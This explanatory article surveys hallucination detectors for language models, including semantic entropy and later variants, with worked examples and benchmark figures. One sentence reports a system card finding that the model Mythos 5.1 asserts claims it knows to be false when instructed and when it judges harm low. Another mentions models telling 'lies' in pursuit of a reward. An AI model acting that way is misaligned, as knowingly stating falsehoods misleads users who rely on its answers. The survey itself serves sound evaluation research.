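# Detecting language-model hallucinations with semantic entropy and logit energy, and the errors each misses

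## How a model scores its words, and how a detector is judged

A large language model is a computer program that answers a question by producing text one piece at a time, using a numerical score to help choose each piece. The text reads smoothly whether or not it is true. Researchers call fluent output that is false, or that the evidence does not support, a hallucination. A hallucination detector tries to flag such output automatically, usually without looking up the facts. It uses numbers the model computes while answering, or compares several of the model's answers.

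Semantic entropy groups several answers to one question by meaning and measures how much they disagree. Strong disagreement suggests that the model is making the answer up. If a model gives the same wrong answer every time, there is no disagreement to measure, so semantic entropy misses the error. Energy scores are meant to catch such errors by using logits, the raw scores from which a model's probabilities are calculated.

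### What counts as a hallucination

Many detection experiments simplify by counting any wrong answer to a factual question as a hallucination. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* also equates the error rate with the hallucination rate, but it reports abstentions, where the model gives no specific answer, separately. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and abstained on the remaining 52%. The older o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong, and abstained on 1%. Ranking the two models by accuracy alone would put o4-mini slightly ahead, even though it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers.

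The testing company Artificial Analysis uses a different denominator. It calculates the hallucination rate by dividing the number of wrong answers by the number of all responses that were not correct, including abstentions and partial answers. By that formula, the same SimpleQA results would give about 33% for gpt-5-thinking-mini and 99% for o4-mini. A model that got 95% of questions right and guessed wrongly at the other 5% would have a rate of 100%. The rate is still useful because it measures how often a model invents an answer when it doesn't have the correct one.

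Longer answers raise another problem, because one answer can contain dozens of claims. For GPT-5.2, OpenAI reports both the percentage of claims with a factual error and the percentage of responses with at least one major error, and the two can differ widely. If each claim had a 2% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, a response with 20 claims would contain at least one error about a third of the time.

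Output can also be unsupported without being entirely invented. *HalluHard* (2026) is a benchmark of 950 conversations about law, research, medicine and coding. Its graders check whether a cited source exists, and then whether it supports the claim. Claude Opus 4.5 hallucinated in about 60% of cases without web search and about 30% with it. On the research questions, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often*, search cut Opus 4.5's reference errors from 38.6% to 7%, but the source still did not support 29.5% of the content, down from 83.9%.

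### How common hallucinations are in 2026

Opus 4.5 has had several successors, and newer figures exist for short questions that models answer from memory. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) uses 6,000 questions on 42 topics to test how well models recall facts and recognize gaps in their knowledge. An October 2026 revision, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, drops the questions that had become too easy. In that autumn's standings, Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon with 11%. The most accurate model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, answered 68% of the questions correctly.

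The test also gives each model a net score, which appears to be the percentage right minus the percentage wrong. Fable 5.1's net score was 46, so it must have answered about 22% of all questions wrongly, which puts its hallucination rate near 69%. Gemini 4 Carbon's net score of 54 implies that it got roughly 59% right and 5% wrong. Fable 5.1, the model with the most knowledge, thus gave over four times as many wrong answers as Gemini 4 Carbon, mainly because it abstained much less.

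Newer models do not always abstain more than their predecessors. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* put Opus 5's rate on the earlier version of the test at 50%, and attributed this to the model's tendency to answer even when uncertain. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, also reports that Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions, and gives both more correct and more incorrect answers. These tests are all deliberately hard, so the rates do not carry over to everyday use, but they show that wrong answers remain common enough to be worth detecting.

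Models seem to hallucinate most about obscure facts. In a side experiment with 350 short questions, HalluHard found that models tended to abstain when asked about entities that do not exist, but hallucinated far more often about rarely cited papers or artworks in local galleries. According to The Decoder, HalluHard's explanation is that such facts appear only in fragments in the training text, which is enough to prompt an answer but not to make it correct.

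### Three ways to be wrong

How a model answers a repeated question matters a great deal for a detector. Suppose a user asks ten times for the birth year of a minor painter born in 1874.

The model may answer 1871, then 1869, then 1880. The literature on semantic entropy calls this confabulation: a wrong answer that changes arbitrarily from sample to sample. Something like it turns up in ordinary use. For Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks and graded the replies to 22 of them. It found a handful of clear failures of consistency, among many reliable answers. (Chatbots on the open market can change from one day to the next, so not all of that variation need come from chance in the choice of words.)

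Or the model may answer 1871 all ten times. This is a self-consistent error, which asking again does not reveal. Outdated facts are plausible examples, since a model that learned an old figure thoroughly is unlikely to produce any other. Full Fact found chatbots presenting outdated information as current.

Finally, the model may answer 1871 in this conversation even though it can produce 1874 under a neutral question, for example because of a misleading prompt or an instruction. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 follows instructions to assert claims it "knows to be false" more often than recent Claude models do, when it judges the harm to be low. An error is of this kind if the model is able to give the right answer, however often it repeats the wrong one, so this kind can overlap with the other two. A misleading prompt could produce the same false year in all ten samples, and the samples alone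 would look the same as those from a model that had never learned the right year.

### From logits to an answer

A model writes in tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands. At each position in the answer, the model computes a number called a logit for every token in the vocabulary. A higher logit makes a token more likely to come next.

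Take an imaginary vocabulary of three tokens and the question "What is the capital of Australia?" The logits are 12 for "Canberra", 8 for "Sydney" and 5 for "Melbourne". A function called softmax turns them into probabilities. It raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and divides each result by the total:

p(token) = exp(logit of the token) / sum of exp(logit) over all tokens

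The three exponentials are about 162,755, 2,981 and 148, and their sum is 165,884. Dividing each by the sum gives probabilities of 0.981, 0.018 and 0.001. Logits of 112, 108 and 105 would give exactly the same probabilities, because softmax depends only on the gaps between the logits and not on their overall height.

The software running the model then draws a token at random according to these probabilities. This step, called sampling, is why the same question can get different answers. In a thousand draws, "Sydney" would come up about 18 times. The software can change the probabilities by dividing every logit by a number called the temperature before applying softmax. At temperature 2, the logits become 6, 4 and 2.5, the probabilities become 0.858, 0.116 and 0.026, and "Sydney" comes up about 116 times in a thousand. At temperature 0.5, the probability of "Canberra" is more than 0.999.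 As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of the token with the highest logit approaches 1. How much a model's answers vary therefore depends partly on the temperature the experimenter chooses, which matters for any detector that relies on that variation.

After each draw, the model adds the chosen token to the text and computes new logits for the next position. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the question and the tokens before it. This product shrinks as the answer gets longer. If every token has probability 0.9, a two-token answer has probability 0.81 and a ten-token answer only 0.35. Length normalisation removes this penalty on longer answers by averaging the logarithms of the token probabilities instead of adding them. Converting the average back into a probability gives both answers a score of 0.9.

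Averaging can hide a low probability on the token that matters, because most tokens in a sentence carry no fact. If nine tokens in a ten-token sentence have probability 0.99 and the one that names the city has 0.3, the normalised score is still 0.88.

### Why token entropy confuses wording with doubt

Entropy measures how widely a probability distribution spreads. It is the sum of each probability times its natural logarithm, with the sign reversed. It is zero when one option has all the probability, and highest when all options are equally likely. For the Canberra example it is about 0.10, against a maximum of 1.10 for three options. Entropy over the possible next tokens is called token entropy, and it measures how uncertain the model is about which token comes next.

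Token entropy can be high even when only the wording of an answer is uncertain. Suppose a model always names Canberra as the capital of Australia, but is equally likely to reply "Canberra" or "The capital is Canberra". At the first position, the tokens "Canberra" and "The" each have probability 0.5, so the entropy is 0.69, the highest possible for two options. A second model that is equally likely to reply "Canberra" or "Sydney" also has an entropy of 0.69, although its two answers contradict each other.

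Scoring whole answers instead of single tokens does not help, because the first model's two sentences are still different strings, each with probability 0.5. The entropy falls to zero only if the two strings are counted as one answer because they mean the same thing, and their probabilities are added.

### What each detector needs from the model

Detectors differ in how much of this machinery they require, and that largely decides who can use them.

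| Level of access | What the detector receives | What it can compute |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | One or more finished answers | Agreement between answers |
| Probabilities | Probabilities of the chosen tokens, sometimes of a few rivals | Answer probability, approximate token entropy |
| Raw logits | The scores before softmax | Energy scores |
| Internal activations | The numbers that the network computes on the way to the logits | Probes |

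A user of a commercial chatbot usually sees only the text. Some APIs also return probabilities for the few most likely tokens. Raw logits and activations are normally available only to the company that runs the model, or to anyone who has downloaded a model with public weights.

The probe in the last row is a small classifier that predicts from a model's activations whether an answer is correct. In the simplest version, a researcher collects a few thousand answers, marks each as right or wrong, and records the activations at one layer, for instance at the last token of the answer. Training leaves the language model unchanged and finds one weight for each activation, so that the weighted sum tends to be high for wrong answers and low for right ones. A probe can pick up a pattern that never shows in the output. But unlike entropy and energy scores in their basic forms, it has to be trained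 on marked examples, and it may learn quirks of the questions in them.

### Judging a detector

Almost every detector returns a score rather than a verdict, with higher scores for more suspect answers. Researchers mostly compare detectors by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen right answer. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

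Suppose a detector scores five answers as follows.

| Answer | Suspicion score | Truth |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | wrong |
| B | 0.7 | right |
| C | 0.6 | wrong |
| D | 0.3 | right |
| E | 0.1 | right |

Two wrong and three right answers make six pairs of one wrong and one right answer. Wrong answer A outranks all three right answers, and wrong answer C outranks D and E but not B. The detector therefore orders five of the six pairs correctly, so its AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. A tie counts as half a correct pair, which matters for detectors that give many answers a score of exactly zero.

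Using a detector means choosing a threshold and flagging every answer that scores above it. Recall is the share of wrong answers that get flagged. The false positive rate at 95% recall is the share of right answers that also get flagged when the threshold is just low enough for recall to reach 95%, so lower is better. In the small example, reaching 95% recall means flagging both wrong answers. That requires a threshold of 0.6, which also flags B, one of the three right answers. Some papers treat right answers as the ones to detect, which leaves AUROC unchanged but can change this rate.

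The two measures can disagree sharply. Suppose a detector scores 100 wrong and 100 right answers. Ninety of the wrong ones score above every right answer, and the other ten score below every right answer, perhaps because the model repeats them with complete confidence. The AUROC is 0.90, which most papers would present as a good result. But to catch 95 of the wrong answers, the threshold has to fall below all the right ones, so the false positive rate is 100%.

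Neither measure depends on how common wrong answers are, but the share of flags that are false alarms does. Suppose a detector catches 95% of wrong answers and flags 20% of right ones. If 500 of 1,000 answers are wrong, it raises 575 flags, and 100 of them are false alarms. If only 100 are wrong, it raises 275 flags, and 180 of them, about two in three, are false alarms.

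## 2023 to 2024: Semantic entropy

Software needs a way to tell that two strings mean the same thing before it can count "Canberra" and "The capital is Canberra" as one answer. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) proposed one in *Semantic Uncertainty* and built semantic entropy on it. A year later, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) published a revised version of the method in Nature, in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. They tested it on newer models and extended it to whole paragraphs. Both teams worked at the University of Oxford and shared three members.

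### The algorithm

The software runs the model on the same question several times, at a temperature above zero so that the answers can differ. It records each answer and its token probabilities. The 2024 paper uses ten answers per question.

The next step is to decide which answers share a meaning. One sentence entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is, and two answers count as equivalent only if each entails the other. Entailment in one direction is not enough, because "She was born in Lyon" entails "She was born in France", and those are different answers.

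The comparison has to include the question, because "Paris" alone asserts nothing, but as a reply to "What is the capital of France?" it means the same as "The capital of France is Paris." Kuhn and colleagues joined the question to each answer, then compared pairs of answers using a separate entailment model. They used DeBERTa-large, a fairly small network that labels a pair of texts as entailment, contradiction or neutral. For most of the 2024 experiments, Farquhar and colleagues instead prompted GPT-3.5, a general-purpose OpenAI model, to pick one of the same three labels.

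The first answer starts a cluster. The software compares each later answer with the first member of every existing cluster, and adds it to a cluster that matches or starts a new one. Ten answers take nine comparisons if they all agree and 45 if they all differ, with each comparison made in two directions. Checking only the first member assumes that if A means the same as B, and B the same as C, then A means the same as C. An entailment model's judgments do not always follow this rule, so the clusters can depend on the order of the answers. Kuhn and colleagues acknowledged this, but saw no noticeable problem in practice.

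The software then adds up the probabilities of the answers in each cluster, rescales the sums so that they total one, and computes their entropy:

p(cluster) = sum of the probabilities of its answers / sum of the probabilities of all sampled answers

semantic entropy = − sum over clusters of p(cluster) × ln p(cluster)

Kuhn and colleagues give the example of a model that answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. Counted as three separate answers, these have an entropy of 0.94 nats (the unit for entropy calculated with natural logarithms). Merging the first two gives clusters with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 and lowers the entropy to 0.33 nats.

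The rescaling matters because the 2024 paper uses length-normalised probabilities, which can add up to more than one. Suppose three answers about the minor painter's birth year are "1871", "He was born in 1871" and "1869", with normalised probabilities of 0.8, 0.9 and 0.5. The 1871 cluster then has a total of 1.7 and the 1869 cluster has 0.5. Dividing each by their sum, 2.2, gives probabilities of 0.77 and 0.23, so the semantic entropy is 0.54.

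The 2023 paper instead estimated the entropy by averaging −ln p(cluster) over the clusters it found. As printed, that formula weights improbable and dominant clusters equally, and it gives 1.20 rather than 0.33 for the Paris example. The research group, OATML, reports in its blog post on the later paper, *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024), that the new formula gave much better results.

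### The discrete version

For models that do not return token probabilities, Farquhar and colleagues proposed a discrete version that estimates p(cluster) as the share of sampled answers in that cluster. If ten answers about the painter split into six for 1871, three for 1869 and one for 1880, the cluster probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

−(0.6 × ln 0.6 + 0.3 × ln 0.3 + 0.1 × ln 0.1) = 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90 nats

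If all ten answers agree, they form one cluster with p = 1, and the entropy is 0 because the logarithm of 1 is 0. If all ten differ, the entropy is ln 10, or 2.30, the maximum for ten samples. The calculation doesn't use the true year, 1874, so ten answers of 1871 get the same score as ten answers of 1874.

With so few samples, the discrete version tends to underestimate entropy, because meanings absent from the samples get no weight. It still performed about as well as the full version in the 2024 experiments.

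Both versions require extra computation. OATML estimates that the whole procedure takes roughly ten times the computation of a single answer, and suggests that about five samples are enough. Later researchers looked for ways to estimate semantic entropy with less computation.

### The 2023 experiments

Kuhn and colleagues tested OPT, an early family of openly available models, in four sizes from 2.7 billion to 30 billion parameters. They used about 8,000 questions from each of two datasets, TriviaQA and CoQA. The model had to answer TriviaQA questions from memory, while CoQA questions were about a supplied passage. They counted an answer as correct if it shared a long enough sequence of words with the reference answer. On 200 hand-checked answers per dataset, this rule matched human grading 96% of the time for TriviaQA and 89% for CoQA.

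The largest model's answers disagreed more on questions it got wrong, but the difference was much smaller on CoQA, where it had a passage to read. On TriviaQA, it got 50.6% of the questions right, and its ten answers to each question fell into an average of 1.89 clusters when it was right and 3.89 when it was wrong. On CoQA, it got 82.3% right, and the averages were 1.27 and 1.77.

| Score (30-billion-parameter OPT) | AUROC on TriviaQA | AUROC on CoQA |
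|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| Length-normalised entropy, no clustering | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Number of clusters | 0.79 | 0.66 |

Clustering improved AUROC only slightly, by less than 0.03 on TriviaQA and less than 0.02 on CoQA. These figures may understate how well the method works, because OATML later reported bugs in the 2023 code that had made its results much worse.

Kuhn and colleagues found that semantic entropy worked best at a sampling temperature of 0.5, where the answers varied enough to expose disagreement but still made sense. At 1.5, many answers were nonsensical strings of words from the passage, and only 61% of the 100 entailment-model judgments they checked were correct. On CoQA, length-normalised entropy did better than semantic entropy at high temperatures. Farquhar and colleagues, however, sampled at temperature 1 and did not find the method particularly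 sensitive to such choices.

### What the authors meant by confabulation

The 2023 paper presented semantic entropy as a general measure of uncertainty. The 2024 paper tied it to confabulations, which are wrong answers that are also arbitrary. Farquhar and colleagues call an answer arbitrary if it depends on irrelevant details such as the random seed, the number that starts the software's random draws. In their example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes correctly names the protein variant KRAS G12C and sometimes incorrectly names KRAS G12D, so chance decides which answer the user sees.

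They set three other sources of error apart:

- errors that a model learned from bad training data, such as common misconceptions, and repeats consistently
- "lies" that a model tells in pursuit of a reward
- systematic failures of reasoning, or of applying what the model learned to new situations

They think these have different causes and need different remedies, even if the resulting text looks the same to a reader. In University of Oxford's *Major research into 'hallucinating' generative models advances reliability of artificial intelligence* (2024), Farquhar said, "If an LLM makes consistent mistakes, this new method won't catch that." He added that confident, systematic failures are the most dangerous. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) later measured an AUROC of just 0.58 for semantic entropy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions.

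Karin Verspoor, who wrote Nature's commentary on the paper, made the same point more critically, telling Scientific American that the paper "only covers one little corner of this space".

### The 2024 experiments on single-sentence answers

Farquhar and colleagues tested LLaMA 2 Chat (7, 13 and 70 billion parameters), Falcon Instruct (7 and 40 billion) and Mistral Instruct (7 billion). All are far weaker than current models, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

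The questions came from five datasets, with 400 test questions from each: TriviaQA (trivia), SQuAD (questions about Wikipedia passages), BioASQ (life sciences), NQ-Open (real Google searches) and SVAMP (elementary-school maths problems). The researchers withheld the passages that normally come with some of these questions, because the models made too few mistakes to study when they had the passages. Wrong answers were therefore more common than in ordinary use of these datasets.

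For each question, the model generated ten answers at temperature 1 for calculating the entropy and one at temperature 0.1 to represent its best answer. GPT-4 compared the low-temperature answer with the reference answer and marked it right or wrong. Each detector had to predict that mark, so the test covered all wrong answers, including those that weren't confabulations.

The three main alternatives to semantic entropy were naive entropy, P(True) and embedding regression. Naive entropy uses the same samples and probabilities but skips the clustering. P(True) is the probability the model gives to "true" when it is shown its own sampled answers and asked whether its best answer is true. The prompt includes up to 20 solved examples to help the model. Embedding regression is a probe on the model's final layer, trained on questions with known answers.

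| Detector | Average AUROC over 30 pairs of model and dataset |
|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.790 |
| P(True) | 0.698 |
| Naive entropy | 0.691 |
| Embedding regression | 0.687 |

Semantic entropy's AUROC lead over naive entropy, almost 0.10, is much larger than in 2023, probably because the answers were longer. The 2024 models replied in full sentences, averaging 96 characters, which leaves more room for differences in wording that clustering can remove. Semantic entropy's AUROC was stable across model families and sizes, between 0.78 and 0.81. Embedding regression got worse when its training questions came from a different dataset than the test questions. P(True) seemed to improve with model size, and Farquhar and colleagues suggested that it might become more competitive with very capable models.

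They also measured how accurate the answers would be if the system refused its most uncertain questions. They computed the accuracy on the remaining questions for every possible share of refusals, then averaged the results. Semantic entropy scored highest on this measure too.

Semantic entropy clearly succeeds in one of their examples. Asked for the function of a protein called STARD10, LLaMA 2 gave three answers: that it regulates the cell's skeleton, that it regulates a step in cell division, and that it breaks down lipids in the liver. Because these answers differ in meaning, the entropy is high, and the model's best answer, which described yet another process, was indeed wrong. The reference answer is that the protein transports lipids.

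Farquhar and colleagues reasonably call their figures a lower bound on how well the method detects confabulations, since the wrong answers in the test included consistent errors that it cannot detect. Their inference that confabulations must be a principal category of error is less convincing. They draw it because embedding regression did worse than their method, even though it can also catch other kinds of error. But a simple probe like this, trained on a few hundred questions, may just detect every kind of error poorly.

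GPT-3.5 judged which answers matched each other, and GPT-4 judged which answers matched the reference. Verspoor, as quoted in Scimex's *Could AI help us detect when AI is lying?*, thought that using one language model to evaluate a method built on another "does seem circular, and might be biased." Farquhar and colleagues checked GPT-4's marks against human ones and chose it because it did best. But a quirk shared by the two OpenAI models could still make the detector look more accurate than it is. For example, if both treated a year and a full date as different answers, GPT-3.5's judgments would raise the entropy and GPT-4 would mark the answer wrong, so the detector would get credit for a correct prediction.

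### Biographies

Longer texts need a different procedure. If a model writes a biography twice, the second version may describe the subject's family at the point where the first described her profession. The two passages differ in meaning without disagreeing about anything. Farquhar and colleagues got around this by turning each claim into questions:

1. A language model splits the biography into separate factual claims.
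2. For each claim, a language model writes six questions that the claim could answer.
3. The model that wrote the biography answers each question three times, as briefly as possible.
4. The software clusters the three new answers together with the original claim, and computes the discrete semantic entropy.
5. The average over the six questions is the claim's score.

Including the original claim in the entropy calculation is important. If the biography gives a birth year of 1948 but the model answers 1950 all three times, the new answers alone have an entropy of 0. Adding the original claim makes the split three to one and raises the entropy to 0.56.

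This version differs from the single-sentence version in two ways. First, DeBERTa compared the answers, and two answers counted as equivalent if at least one entailed the other and neither contradicted the other. Second, if more than half of the answers to a question contained phrases such as "unknown" or "not available", the software set the entropy to its maximum.

The test used GPT-4's biographies of 21 people who have a Wikipedia page but no extensive coverage elsewhere. The researchers checked the 150 claims in these biographies by hand and found that 45 were false. GPT-4 did not return token probabilities at the time, so they could not test naive entropy or embedding regression. They instead compared discrete semantic entropy with an adapted P(True) and a plain self-check that asked GPT-4 whether the claim was likely to be true. Discrete semantic entropy had a higher AUROC than both.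 P(True) gave slightly better accuracy only once the system was rejecting more than about 20% of the claims.

This is a small test, and claims from the same biography are probably not independent. The procedure also takes a lot of computation, since checking 150 claims with 18 new answers each requires 2,700 answers. Farquhar and colleagues say the main source of mistakes is how the questions are written, because a question can miss the obvious point of a claim.

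### Questions with several right answers

Semantic entropy produces a false alarm when it gives a right answer a high score. This can happen when a question has more than one right answer, such as "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War." A model that names each faction in five samples out of ten gets an entropy of 0.69, even though all ten answers are right.

Ilia and Aziz (2024), in *Variability Need Not Imply Error*, made this objection with the question "What is a date?", which could be about a calendar, a fruit or an evening out. They proposed a different score, ProbAR, which is the share of sampled answers that a classifier judges acceptable. They compared the two scores on OPT models, partly using ambiguous questions about a passage. For 50 of these ambiguous questions, they grouped the answers by hand to rule out errors by the entailment model. Semantic entropy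 still did clearly worse than ProbAR, even when ProbAR relied on its automatic classifier.

Ambiguity may not explain the whole gap. ProbAR, which has a second language model inspect the answers, also did better on unambiguous questions. Ilia and Aziz attribute this to its ability to catch confident errors.

Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled test in *Why Don't You Know?*. They wrote 539 questions in three versions each: one with a single right answer, one where any of several answers would do, and one too vague to answer without asking for clarification. Their score measures how much accuracy improves as the system discards its most uncertain answers. It is 0 for discarding at random and 1 for a perfect ordering. Averaged over five models, semantic entropy scored 0.589 on the questions with one right answer and 0.429 on those with several.

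On a mix of the vague and single-answer questions, the score dropped to 0.444. This drop has a different cause. The right response to a vague question was to ask for clarification, so a model that kept answering the same reading of the question would be marked wrong despite its low entropy. That would be a missed error, not a false alarm.

All 16 methods in the test, including semantic entropy, performed worse on the questions with several answers, but semantic entropy's rank among them rose from sixth to first.

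### Answers at different levels of detail

Even when a question has one right answer, a model may give it more or less precisely. Farquhar and colleagues report that LLaMA 2, asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, sometimes said 1998 and sometimes 1 October 1998. The full date entails the year but not vice versa, so the two-way entailment test put the answers in separate clusters and the detector flagged a confabulation. The entailment model made no logical mistake, but the two-way rule is too strict for a user who only wants the year.

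This gets worse as a model elaborates more. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) describes an experiment where several samples correctly named Canberra as the capital of Australia, then added invented details about its region, history or statistics. Because the details differed, hardly any answer entailed another, and the entropy was near its maximum even though nearly all the samples agreed on the city. The high entropy was in a sense justified, since the details were made up, but it was useless for judging the answer to the question. The remedy was to extract a short answer from each sample and cluster those answers.

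### Mistakes by the entailment model

Some false alarms occur because the entailment model misjudges whether two answers mean the same thing. Kuhn and colleagues labelled 300 examples from each dataset by hand and found the model 92.7% accurate on TriviaQA and 95.3% on CoQA. An audit in *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) found a similar accuracy of 94%. Most of the mistakes in that audit were equivalent answers wrongly split into separate groups, such as two long-winded ways of saying "I am not sure".

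Even small error rates like these add up over a set of ten answers. Suppose the entailment model misses 5% of true matches, independently each time. When all ten answers agree, it has nine matches to find and a 37% chance of missing at least one. Splitting a single answer from the other nine raises the entropy from 0 to 0.33, the same as in the Paris example, where the one different answer was "London".

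The accuracy also depends on how similar the answers are in form. Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, picked 1,000 pairs of correct answers that differed greatly in length, such as "It is Paris." and "The capital city of France is indeed Paris." Entailment models gave these pairs an average similarity of only 0.29. This doesn't necessarily contradict the audits, which used ordinary samples of short answers, where pairs that differ so much in length are probably rarer.

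Small software choices can also have large effects. The experiment with the Canberra answers originally put each answer into a "Question: … Answer: …" template to give the entailment model context. The template was unlike the model's training text, and it lowered the entailment probabilities even for nearly identical answers. Removing the template fixed the problem.

Semantic entropy can be informative even when the clustering is imperfect. In *Measuring large language model uncertainty in women's health using semantic entropy*, a study of medical exam questions, clustering succeeded on only 30% of the questions. On the subset that experts checked, semantic entropy still separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.97, compared with 0.57 for perplexity, a score based on the average token probability.

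Entailment models also make the opposite mistake, merging answers that differ in meaning. In an example from OATML, the system treated "brain" and "central nervous system" as the same answer to a question about which organ encephalitis inflames. Such a merge lowers the entropy and can hide an error.

Better comparisons between answers seem to help. Hoche and colleagues trained a model to judge whether two answers to a question state the same fact, using pairs of correct answers as matches and pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer as mismatches. Adding it to semantic entropy and several related methods improved 120 of 126 results, and the best combination averaged an AUROC of 0.76, against 0.68 for the strongest method without it. For very short answers, though, an entailment model may not be worth using. When *Anchor and Check* (2026) replaced exact string matching with a small entailment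 model on TriviaQA and NQ-Open, the AUROC of every agreement-based method fell by 0.011 to 0.026.

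## 2024 to 2026: Measures built on semantic entropy

Semantic entropy treats two answers as either the same or different, and it usually needs five to ten answers per question. Researchers have since developed scores that measure degrees of similarity, and others that reduce computation by using only a few answers or a single one. Most of these scores still miss errors that the model repeats with confidence.

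### Degrees of similarity

The two-way entailment rule puts "1998" and "1 October 1998" in separate clusters, just as it does "1998" and "2001". *Kernel Language Entropy* (Nikitin, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) replaced the clusters with a graph that links every pair of sampled answers. An entailment model compares each pair in both directions. Each direction adds 1 to the link's weight for an entailment, 0.5 for a neutral result and 0 for a contradiction, so the weights range from 0 to 2.

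The next step turns these weights into a matrix of similarities, using a formula that describes how heat would spread along the links during a time t. The method scales the matrix so that its diagonal adds up to one. The eigenvalues of the matrix, a set of numbers that summarise its structure, then add up to one as well, so they have an entropy just as probabilities do:

kernel language entropy = − sum over eigenvalues of λ × ln λ

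If the answers all contradict each other, the eigenvalues are equal and the entropy is at its maximum. If the answers are similar, one eigenvalue dominates and the entropy is low. For only two answers with a link of weight w, the eigenvalues stand in the ratio 1 to exp(−2wt). Setting t to 1 gives these scores:

| Two sampled answers | Link weight | Discrete semantic entropy | Kernel language entropy |
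|---|---|---|---|
| "1998", "1998" | 2 | 0 | 0.09 |
| "1998", "1 October 1998" | 1.5 | 0.69 | 0.19 |
| "1998", "2001" | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

With ten identical answers instead of two, the score is practically zero.

Nikitin and colleagues tested 12 models on the five datasets of the Nature paper, with ten answers per question. The best version of their score needs only the text of the answers. For LLaMA 2 Chat with 70 billion parameters, its average AUROC was 0.79, compared with 0.70 for semantic entropy. For Falcon Instruct with 40 billion parameters, its average was 0.79, compared with 0.75, although it did slightly worse than semantic entropy on one dataset.

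Nguyen, Payani and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *Beyond Semantic Entropy*, argued that graded similarity matters more as answers get longer. On one dataset, they found that the number of clusters rose steeply with the length of the answers. Once all ten answers sit in clusters of their own, discrete semantic entropy is at its maximum, however close or far apart the answers are. Their alternative, semantic nearest neighbour entropy (SNNE), skips the clustering and uses the similarities directly:

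SNNE = − average over answers i of ln( sum over answers j of exp( f(i, j) / τ ) )

Here f(i, j) is the similarity between two answers, from 0 to 1, and τ is a scale factor, 1 by default. The sum includes each answer's similarity to itself. In their experiments, f was ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words that two answers share in the same order, with gaps allowed, relative to the answers' lengths. For example, "1998" and "October 1998" have a similarity of 0.67.

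Suppose a model answers the question about BSkyB's digital service three times. Each set of answers below forms three clusters, so the two sets have the same semantic entropy.

| Three sampled answers | Discrete semantic entropy | SNNE |
|---|---|---|
| "1998", "October 1998", "1 October 1998" | 1.10 | −1.89 |
| "1998", "March 2001", "12 June 1995" | 1.10 | −1.55 |

A higher SNNE means more uncertainty, so the contradictory dates now look more suspect than the compatible ones. Three identical answers would score −2.10, the lowest possible value for three answers, whether or not the date is right.

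However, answers can share most of their words without sharing a meaning. "It launched in 1995", "It launched in 1998" and "It launched in 2001" contradict each other but have three of their four words in common. Their SNNE is −1.94, so they look more certain than the three compatible dates. Nguyen and colleagues asked for answers as brief as possible in their question-answering tests, which probably kept this problem small.

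Across six models and five question-answering datasets, SNNE's average AUROC was between 0.80 and 0.84, against 0.78 to 0.82 for semantic entropy. The gain per model was 0.01 to 0.04. Part of this gain may come from the grading, because an answer counted as correct if it shared enough words with the reference answer, and SNNE also rewards shared words. In a test on SQuAD, using ten answers instead of five raised the AUROC only from 0.78 to 0.79.

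The gain from kernel language entropy mostly disappeared in this comparison. The text-only version that had done best in 2024 tied with discrete semantic entropy on two of the six models and did worse on the other four. A version that also used token probabilities beat semantic entropy by about 0.01. The two studies used different models and graded answers differently, so it is hard to say which result is more typical.

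Graded similarity helped much more with summaries. Nguyen and colleagues measured how well each score identified summaries that differed from a reference, on a scale where 0 is random and 1 is perfect. With one of their two quality measures, discrete semantic entropy scored 0.37, kernel language entropy 0.56 and SNNE 0.64. This tests summary quality in general, and a summary can differ from the reference without containing anything false.

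### Getting more from fewer answers

Drawing fewer answers saves money but makes the entropy estimate worse, and even ten answers are often too few. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (McCabe, Melamed and colleagues, 2025) compared discrete semantic entropy computed from ten answers with a reference value computed from 100 answers and their probabilities. The ten-answer value was too low on average because some meanings were missing from the sample.

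Ecologists have the same problem when they estimate how many species live in a forest from a limited number of sightings. They often count the species seen only once, because if there are many, there are probably others that nobody has seen. The ten answers about the minor painter split six, three and one by meaning. Only one answer in ten has a meaning that no other answer shares, so the meanings in the sample account for an estimated 90% of the probability. A standard formula that uses this estimate to correct the entropy raises the entropy from 0.90 to 1.06.

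McCabe and colleagues combined this approach with a second estimate of the number of meanings, which uses the entailment probabilities between answers. Their correction brought the entropy closer to the reference value for all 20 combinations of model and dataset. However, their entropy estimates were worse at detecting wrong answers than the estimated number of meanings alone. SNNE ranked sixth of the ten methods they compared, so its lead in the earlier study may not be general either.

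If all ten answers agree, no meaning occurs only once, and the ecologists' formula leaves the entropy at zero.

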